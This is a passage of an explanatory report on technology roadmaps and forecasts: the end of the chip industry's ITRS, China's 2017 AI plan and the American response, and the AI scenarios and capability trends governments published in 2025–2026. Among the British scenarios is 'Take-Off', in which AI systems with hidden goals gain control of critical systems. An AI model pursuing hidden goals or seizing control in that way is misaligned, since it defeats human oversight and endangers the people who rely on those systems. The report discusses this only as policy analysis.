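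These cases were hard to tell apart in advance. In the 2001 edition, the editors divided the red entries into targets that the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, and targets that it would never reach, but they gave both kinds the same colour.

### Why the international roadmap closed

The ITRS depended on many companies needing to coordinate, and their number fell with every generation of chips. In 2001 well over a dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. By 2016 four could, and GlobalFoundries dropped out two years later. Each new factory cost billions of dollars, and fewer firms sold enough chips to pay for one. SEMATECH shrank for similar reasons. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had all left by 2015, when a New York university absorbed what remained.

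A company with only two serious rivals also has more to lose by telling them its plans. The names of chip generations stopped being comparable because companies began to choose them for their own purposes. "You just call it 10-nanometer," Chiang told the Computer History Museum about TSMC's technology, which he said had dimensions closer to those of Intel's 14-nanometre technology.

The market had also split. The 2001 edition had already noted that memory and processors no longer improved at the same pace. Later, phone makers wanted chips that used little power, data centres wanted speed, and memory makers began to stack cells vertically. A single table of feature sizes could not serve them all well. The Semiconductor Industry Association withdrew its support, and the last edition came out in 2016.

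### The roadmaps that followed

The engineering society IEEE took over much of the work in 2016 as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), again with Gargini as chair. The IRDS starts with what computers, phones and data centres will need and works back to the components. Its notation is also meant to restore a common measure. The generation that companies call 3 nanometres is labelled "G48M24" because its gates are 48 nanometres apart and its finest wires are 24 nanometres apart.

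In 2023 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research on behalf of chip companies, published a separate American roadmap, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies Roadmap, with money from the US government. It covers energy use, security and training as well as chips, and focuses particularly on packaging, the technology for connecting chips to one another and to the rest of a computer. The roadmap was intended to guide public research spending, which has become less dependable. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the organisation that was supposed to run a national chip research centre.

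These documents are useful to researchers and funding agencies, but they don't set the industry's pace as the old roadmap may once have done. TSMC, Intel and Samsung announce their own generations and dates. A supplier planning for the late 2020s would probably learn more from the roadmap of ASML, which shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes four generations of machines on that roadmap, including a more precise form of EUV now entering early production.

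### Chip progress without a common roadmap

Chips have continued to improve since 2016, but their components have shrunk more slowly. TSMC started volume production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025, so the interval grew from two years to three. The gains in density have also clearly become smaller. TSMC said its 5-nanometre technology fitted 1.8 times as much logic into a given area as the generation before, but for 2 nanometres it gave a density gain of about 15%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is for a whole chip, including memory and other circuits that shrink less.

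The last ITRS predicted that after 2021 it would no longer pay to make transistors smaller and that companies would build upwards instead. The predicted date was too early, but the prediction was largely right about the direction.

Much of the progress now comes from packaging. When Chiang returned to TSMC in 2009, the wires on circuit boards had barely shrunk in twenty years, so graphics chips had to sit far from their memory. He estimated the resulting loss at about 30% in speed and 60% in power. He proposed mounting the chips side by side on a piece of silicon with much finer wires, and his simulations showed a benefit equal to almost two generations of shrinking. Chang gave him 400 engineers and $100 million. At first a single customer ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang became "a joke in the company". A cheaper version later helped TSMC win Apple's business, and AI chips made the technology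 far more valuable than he had expected.

In 2001 the experts also predicted that chips and packages would have to become more closely integrated, and that several chips in one package might cost less than a single large one. TSMC's founders had discussed packaging from the beginning and rejected it because the profit margins were low. The forecast was right, but it was one of TSMC's own managers who persuaded the company to reconsider, eight years after the forecast, with an argument about a particular customer's problem.

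The end of the ITRS did not cause the slowdown. Intel said in 2015 that its interval between generations had grown to about two and a half years, and its 10-nanometre chips, planned for 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. TSMC meanwhile kept to a two-year interval until 2020. It evidently did not need a public timetable to keep that pace in an industry with three leading chip makers and one supplier of EUV machines.

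The timetable may still have been useful in the 1990s, when many more chip makers and suppliers had to be ready at the same time. The roadmap closed largely because so few companies were left to coordinate, and those that remained could make private agreements, as they did with ASML in 2012. To measure the roadmap's effect from its closure, we would need an industry that lost its roadmap while it had dozens of competing firms.

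## China's AI plan of 2017 and the American response

In 2017, a year after the international chip roadmap ended, China's government set targets for artificial intelligence (AI) in a country with thousands of technology companies and about thirty provincial governments. By the official count, the industry passed its 2030 size target in 2025. But the count depends heavily on what officials include, and many provinces had AI policies before the national plan. The plan seems to have had its clearest effect on local officials, who issued more policies and promised more than Beijing had asked for. Americans who wanted a stronger response to China could also quote a date from the plan, although the reasons for the U.S. restrictions on chip exports were older.

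### Three dates and three sizes

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's targets in English.

| Year | Promised position | Core AI industry, yuan | Related industries, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | level with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
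| 2025 | major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies leading the world | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | world-leading throughout, the "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

Only the plan's targets for industry size are precise enough to score. They required the core AI industry to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year after that, which is not especially fast for a young industry. The plan's goals for China's global standing are much bolder, but nobody can say exactly when a country becomes the world's primary centre of innovation.

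The State Council thought China already led the world in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It promised to assess progress annually and adjust the plan as the technology changed.

### How a central target moves local money

The State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and attract private capital, but it named no sum in the plan's section on resources. It put a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the plan. The industry ministry then added concrete measures of progress up to 2020 in a three-year action plan, published in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

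Provinces and cities accounted for 59% of government spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48% in 2007–2011, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China's economy, describes the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that they would be rewarded for promoting AI. They responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and changing local policies. The signal could work even on mayors who did not believe the forecast, as long as the people who decided on promotions took it seriously.

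Local governments could also invest through guidance funds, which date from 2005. Central and local governments set up these funds with private venture capital to invest in sectors the state has chosen (Wei, Ang and Jia, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*). A national plan for AI signals to fund managers that AI is a safe choice. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments rely more on financial support than on commands to align AI firms with central goals.

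The central government also favoured particular companies. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, which summarises earlier research by Roberts and colleagues, describes the government's "stamp of approval" and a "national team" of private companies that received preferential treatment. In November 2017 the science ministry gave Baidu responsibility for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

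### The provinces that moved first

Much of this activity began before the plan. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, reports that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017, and anyone who saw only the later plans would think the provinces were obeying Beijing. Zeng argues that many provinces were continuing old policies under a new name to win central support, a tactic he calls "old wine in a new bottle". British research councils probably did something similar when they reported how much of their spending fitted the Foresight priorities.

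The central government had also started earlier. In May 2016 four of its agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which is available in English from CSET. In May 2017, two months before the State Council published its plan, the science ministry announced that AI would join the country's largest state research projects, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018).

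Zeng concludes that the national plan was an upgrade of local initiatives, driven by competition for resources. This explains the plan's origins better than it explains what followed. Nesta counted at least 30 AI policies from more than 20 provinces between the plan's release and the end of 2018, roughly twice the yearly rate in Zeng's figures for 2015 and 2016, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of document. The local targets for 2020 added up to a core industry of 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target for that year and more than the national target for 2025. Provinces had no need to set such high targets if they were only relabelling old plans.

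Investors also reacted to the plan. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reports that shares in CSG Smart Science & Technology rose by as much as 9.3%. This single example is weak evidence of a wider effect, since a reporter is likely to pick a share that moved.

### What the state funds bought

If the plan steered public investment, government funds should have favoured AI more than private investors did. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the data to check this. It traces the investments of 1,863 government funds, which had put 73% of their money into other funds, through up to four layers of ownership to companies that made products or provided services. Between 2000 and 2023, $184 billion of this money went to 9,623 AI firms.

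AI made up 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of the private funds'. If the government funds had invested the same share as the private funds, they would have put about $16 billion less into AI, a small difference for a national priority. But private investors also knew about the plan, so their share doesn't show what would have happened without it. The timing also provides little evidence that the plan increased investment. The government funds' AI investment had grown steadily since 2015, two years before the plan. From 2019, local and central governments set up only 115 new funds a year, compared with 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, because the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

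The government may have influenced private investors more than these shares suggest. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, about 71% got government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen a firm directly than when the money came through another fund, so they seem to have valued the government's choice of a firm more than the money itself. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim to have proved what caused these patterns, and officials may have found promising firms earlier than private investors did.

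When government funds invested, the firms they chose had produced about a third as much software as the privately backed ones. Their output then grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than the privately backed firms' output. This counts against the suspicion that officials mostly wasted the money, though fast growth is easier from a low base.

Other economists have used the provincial policies to study AI's effect on companies. Firms that invest in AI may already be better managed than their rivals, so a simple comparison can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) therefore uses the number of AI policies in force in a firm's province as an influence on investment from outside the firm. It counts 1,343 such policies between 2016 and 2022. This method can show how local policy affected firms, but it does not separate policies that the national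 plan inspired from those that provinces would have adopted without it.

### A target passed five years early

China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, said the country's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and a fifth above the 2030 target. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) attributes the estimate to a research institute under Li's ministry.

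Local figures show how loose the definition is. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total. That implies about 700 billion for the whole country, whereas the national institute's figures for 2025 imply about 860 billion for 2024. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) reports more than 550 billion yuan for that city in 2025 after growth of over 30%, which suggests roughly 420 billion in 2024. Together, the 2024 figures for Beijing and Shanghai exceed the national total implied by Beijing's report. Shanghai may have included related industries, but Nesta had already noted that the line between these and the core is fuzzy.

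Counts of AI companies differ even more. Li put the number at about 6,200 for 2025, while Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million firms whose registration mentioned AI or a related term such as "big data" or "automation". Officials with so much freedom to decide what counts could have reported success almost whatever happened. The industry has clearly grown a lot, but the official figures cannot show by how much it beat the plan.

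The newer targets concern the use of AI more than the size of the industry. In its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council called for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party included AI Plus in its guidelines for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Caixin Global's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) also lists a secure supply of core AI technology by 2027 among the government's aims. Officials can define a penetration rate as loosely as the size of an industry. More than 30% of large manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025, but that share could include both factories with a single inspection camera and factories that AI largely runs.

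### Language models from outside the plan

The plan does little to explain China's large language models, the Chinese AI that now attracts most attention abroad. In 2017 the State Council's research priorities included big data, swarm intelligence, autonomous systems and combinations of human and machine intelligence. It also sought better unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, and models "with natural language understanding at the core". Both are relevant to language models, but they were two items on a very long list. Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only a month before the plan appeared.

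The ministry did not assign language models to any of the four companies on the original national team. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and private investors backed Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Alibaba built one of China's leading families of language models, although the ministry had chosen it for city management. All three companies decided for themselves to invest in language models.

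The state may still have helped indirectly. The city of Beijing responded to the national plan with its own program and a new research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which released one of China's first very large language models in 2021. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* presents the city's response as typical of how local governments fill in the details of central plans. The State Council had also called for more researcher training and open sharing of software, and Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But these companies also had a commercial reason to release their models openly, since doing so helps a company that is behind win users.

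Zeng's argument fits this history well. He credited China's progress mainly to profit-seeking private companies and said foreigners exaggerated Beijing's ability to direct them. He also thought foreigners exaggerated how far Chinese AI had advanced, but that judgment now looks wrong.

### How Washington used the plan

The White House published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016, nine months before China's plan. In that plan, the State Council wrote that developed countries were making AI a major strategy and that China had to seize the initiative. Each government could therefore point to the other's plans. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reports that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives by April 2019. The United States had just added a White House initiative and a Pentagon strategy, and it would very likely have adopted similar policies without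 the Chinese plan.

The plan mattered more to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission said it took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It explicitly gave that ambition as a reason for the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until spending reached $32 billion in 2026.

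Many Americans also admired how China seemed to be pursuing the goal. A 2019 report for Congress, which Zeng quotes, said most analysts saw "a distinct advantage" in China's unified effort across the whole government. If Zeng is right, the provinces were competing for subsidies, and these analysts mistook that for a coordinated campaign.

US controls on chip exports to China began before the plan. In 2015, the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing centres because it linked them to work on nuclear weapons. In October 2022, it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to keep them from China's military and from mass surveillance. One official said in the announcement that China sought to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan strengthened the case for controls, but the earlier worry about military computing would probably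 have led to similar ones once AI chips became important.

People who defend the export controls today hardly need to cite the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues from production figures that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

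The most ambitious proposal came in November 2024 from another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. It recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). The Chinese plan's targets don't include such AI. The rapid progress of American language models influenced the recommendation at least as much as the plan did, because it had made such AI seem much closer than it had in 2017.

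### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race that somebody will win gives governments more reason to fear one another and less reason to cooperate. Developers who think they are in a race may then cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict grows. The argument resembles Merton's example of two governments that help to bring about a war by preparing for it. In 2019, CNAS also warned that belief in a race could lead countries to rush unsafe systems into use.

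China's 2017 plan gave American officials evidence that China really was a rival. In it, the State Council stated its goal for AI and called for closer cooperation between civilian and military AI research. The National Interest's *Explained* summarises the argument of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, who sees the United States and China competing for talent, data and government commitment.

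Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept part of this reply. They write that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, and cite China's goals as an example. Even when a rival is real, people can make the rivalry more dangerous by how they respond. It is harder to show that the rhetoric changed anything. Showing this would require finding a decision, such as a company shortening its safety tests, that people made because of the language of a race and would not have made because of ordinary commercial competition.

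Colin Garvey, who studied the American alarm about Japan in the 1980s, has compared it with the response to China. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), he calls the contest that followed Japan's Fifth Generation announcement the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power, and looks for lessons for the present one. He had been careful about the parallel in 2018, writing that the Chinese threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". But he also described China's goal as "world domination in AI", which goes well beyond what the State Council wrote.

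The American alarm over China's plan most resembles the earlier alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project in who raised it. Like Feigenbaum, who warned about Japan, some of those who warned about China had a commercial interest. The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which could gain from more public spending on AI. That interest is a reason to check their claims, but the warnings about China have held up much better than those about Japan. The Fifth Generation machines never found a market, while Chinese companies now compete closely with American ones.

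### The gap in 2026

How close the competition is depends on the measure, and in computing power China is far behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of the largest Chinese AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

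The 90% range for this estimate is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper figure is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed this one. Comparing the largest sites does not measure the two countries' total capacity, but the gap in chip production is also very large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

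The models are much closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026.

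These figures leave out models that companies have not released, so the real gap may be larger. China can still reasonably claim to have met the 2025 goal of leading the world in some technologies, since a Chinese company makes the best open-weight model. The goal for 2030 is further away. An American company, Anthropic, had the highest score overall, and Cottier and Bye expect the Inner Mongolian site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

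Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls, which limit its most important ways of increasing production. If China misses its 2030 goal mainly because of a chip shortage, the plan will have been partly self-defeating, because Americans cited its ambition when they restricted the chips. The plan's contribution to the shortage would be small, however, since the United States was already restricting chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015.

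## Official AI forecasts and scenarios in 2025 and 2026

Governments outside China publish much about the future of AI, but few of their documents give a date or a probability. British officials describe five versions of 2030 without ranking them by likelihood. An international team of scientists reviews the evidence, and a British institute measures how fast AI models improve. An adviser to the European Commission has proposed that Europe hold 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Most dated forecasts come from private forecasters and AI companies. Officials evidently read these documents, but there is hardly any evidence that one led to a budget change.

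### Scenarios without odds

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five questions that were both important and hard to answer, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each question had two extreme answers, which gave 32 combinations. The office discarded those that made no sense, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to pick the five most varied and informative. Officials added job losses as a sixth question and rewrote all the scenarios for *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the office published in June 2026.

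| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | limited use, little growth, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | the same | freely available models catch up, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | an economic boom in which people still supervise most work |
| Transformation Economy | the same | many office workers lose their jobs, and profits go abroad |
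| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new. This avoids a self-defeating forecast, because preventing the harms in Take-Off would not prove that scenario wrong. The office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. But the range of scenarios is still a forecast. It in effect rules out a standstill, because even the lowest capability score stands for AI that is substantially better than in 2026.

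In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios and gives a historical comparison for each. If progress stalls, as the speed of airliners did after 1960, AI in 2030 will do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did, AI will be a useful assistant. If it continues, as in Moore's law, AI will handle many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work. Moore's law is an odd comparison for a trend that simply continues, since chip companies worked hard to keep to it.

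Scenario studies also become outdated quickly. The first British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but did not become public until April 2025. Its replacement came out 14 months later.

The United States has stopped producing its best-known official scenarios. Starting in 1997, the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* about every four years, with reports covering up to twenty years ahead. The 2021 edition described five possible worlds in 2040. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group that wrote the reports. Her office said the draft of the next edition violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. It did not release the draft with the announcement, so outsiders could not judge the complaint. Forecasts that conflict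 with a government's priorities may be the most useful, but an office inside that government is badly placed to publish them.

### The scientists' review

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments requested the review at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic commented on a draft, but the writers kept full control of the text. The report makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations has its own scientific panel, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites that panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026.

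Bengio and his co-authors use the OECD's four scenarios for the years to 2030 and call all of them plausible. They also quote probabilities, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts. Experts in one survey saw an even chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In a pilot study, researchers asked whether six years of AI progress might happen in two years during the next few years. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%.

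The review also extrapolates from the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years and had reached 30 minutes. At that rate, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. The review cautions that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information.

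Four months later, the Government Office for Science quoted a much steeper trend from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI completes about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The two trends use different success rates and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a minister who had read only one of them would have a very different idea of 2028 depending on which one it was.

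### A trend that kept getting steeper

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, sometimes before their release. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the report as a source of hard numbers for a debate "often driven by speculation".

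The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the testers measure one of these trends. They give a model self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the time needed for the rest. From the model's results, they calculate the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. They then fit a curve to the results of the best models at each date.

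In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the length after two years would be about 2 hours at the first rate and about 9 hours at the second.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | about 9 hours |

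Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The testers could not say by how much, because both models solved nearly all of the longest test tasks. Only six tasks took a human expert eight hours or more. The institute also limited how much text each model could process per task, because without a limit the success rates were too high to calculate a task length.

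The estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range does not account for a change in pace, and the pace then changed. The institute states that its curve "is not a future prediction".

### Fifteen per cent by 2030

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the president of the European Commission a blueprint with ten proposed initiatives. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that each has an aim for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. The most specific aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from less than 5% today to 15%. Snabe had planned a conventional report for March 2027, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait. According to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder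 til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he believes Europe has 12 to 18 months to get started. He gives no probability that Europe will reach the target.

Tripling Europe's share of the world's AI capacity is much harder than tripling the capacity itself. If the world's capacity grows tenfold by 2030, Europe's has to grow thirtyfold to triple its share. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special compute zones submission* describes the Commission's earlier goal of tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If Europe's AI capacity only tripled while the world's grew tenfold, officials could still report success even though Europe's share had fallen from 5% to 1.5%.

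The research organisation RAND had advised the Commission to make this change and set targets as a percentage of global capacity. In September 2026 a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed the same figure, 15% by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. Snabe published his figure eleven weeks later. He may have taken it from the group, or both may have drawn on the same advice.

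The target is more like the goals China set in 2017 than like the chip roadmaps. It is an ambition with a date, but no group of companies has agreed to it. Europe could also build everything it planned and still miss the target if other countries built more.

### Where the documents went

The British scenarios certainly have readers. The Government Office for Science writes that departments across government used the first set to test their policies and that the set is in regular demand. This would count as take-up if a department had changed a policy as a result, but the office, which is describing its own product, names neither a department nor a policy.

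Official documents cite one another more visibly than anyone else cites them. The International AI Safety Report uses the OECD's scenarios, and the Government Office for Science cites the report. The AI Security Institute helped write the British scenarios and provides part of the Safety Report's secretariat. All of these bodies draw on METR's measurements. When they agree that AI is advancing quickly, their assessments are therefore not independent.

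The first International AI Safety Report came close to influencing a California act of September 2025, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. The act's opening findings refer to the principles of a state expert group that had cited the report. Two of the group's writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on the second International AI Safety Report. But the act's sponsor had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, three months before the interim version of the first report appeared, so the report cannot have prompted the effort to pass a law, though it may have improved the arguments for it.

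Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published the private scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. A few weeks after publication, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a *New York Times* podcast that he had read it. His statement shows that the scenario reached the top of government, but not that it influenced policy. By the British office's account, American policy had already turned from safety towards growth.

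Most of the European funding predates the target. Two weeks before Snabe's blueprint appeared, the Commission was already planning about €30 billion of large AI computing centres, with €10 billion from public funds and the rest from private investors, DW reports. The Commission had also proposed a new technology investment fund the week before. The blueprint is not binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026), and the Commission has promised only to review it. The target can be credited with new spending only if a later budget includes money that was not in these earlier plans.

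Of these cases, the AI Security Institute's measurements could perhaps change people's work most directly. The institute shares them with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses and has published guidance on using AI to find weaknesses in software. A company that followed the guidance would work differently. But the trend in the measurements may have added little, since the centre could have learned what the new models could do from a single test. None of these cases provides evidence about outcomes.

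### Most forecasts were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

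Other evaluations found more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the pace described in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

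| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | survey median | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks): 60% by end of 2025 | survey median | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks): 62% by end of 2025 | survey median | 82% |
| FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath: even chance of 75% by 2030 | experts quoted in the Safety Report | 94% by September 2026 |
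| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts show how wrong longer-range predictions can be. The survey was almost exactly right about the end of 2025, but within about seven months of the Safety Report's publication, models had far exceeded a score that experts had given only a 50% chance of being reached by 2030. A government that relied on that forecast would have been off by at least three years.

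Todd's general conclusion should be discounted somewhat. He chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that others were too cautious favors his own position. His figure for FrontierMath was also unusually low, since the survey's median respondent had expected a higher score a year earlier. Still, he judged his own forecasts too slow, and the forecasters seem to agree with him. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, based on LEAP's regular survey of both groups, reports that they raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

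"AI 2027", by contrast, forecast faster progress than occurred, but its error was smaller than its critics might have expected. It placed the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the forecast pace, and from about mid-2027 to late 2028 at 75%. They expect slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further, unless AI speeds up its own development.

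### What a wrong date costs

The institute's two doubling times show what happens when a forecast is too slow. Suppose a government wants to protect hospital computers before AI can reliably do eight hours of expert hacking, and the work takes three years. Starting from 16 minutes, AI needs about five doublings to reach eight hours. At 8 months per doubling, this takes 39 months, so the hospitals are ready three months early. At 4.7 months, it takes 23 months, and the hospitals are exposed for more than a year. A government could make this mistake by relying on the 8-month estimate, which its own testers revised three months later.

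A forecast that overestimates the pace of AI progress wastes money and can commit a government to the wrong remedy. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. Self-driving cars are a likely example. Experts expect their use to be limited even in 2030, so a city that stopped training bus drivers today would soon have too few. Repeated false alarms would also make officials less willing to act on the next warning, even if it was right.

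The two errors partly cancel out when a government uses a forecast of what AI can do to prepare for its use. The Safety Report cites evidence that medical AI often takes another three to five years to come into use after it matches doctors in the laboratory, because of regulation, installation and training. A health ministry that expected the technology three years too late might still be about right on when hospitals would start using it. Cyber defenders can't count on a similar delay, because attackers can use new AI capabilities without waiting for approval.

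### Companies that forecast their own products

Officials in the older cases could sometimes fund the technology they forecast. MITI spent about $417 million on the Fifth Generation project over eleven years. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of training one leading model at roughly $500 million, which is more than MITI's total before adjusting for inflation. They also report that Meta planned to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion. The EU's €10 billion can influence where some data centres are built, but it will not determine how fast AI advances.

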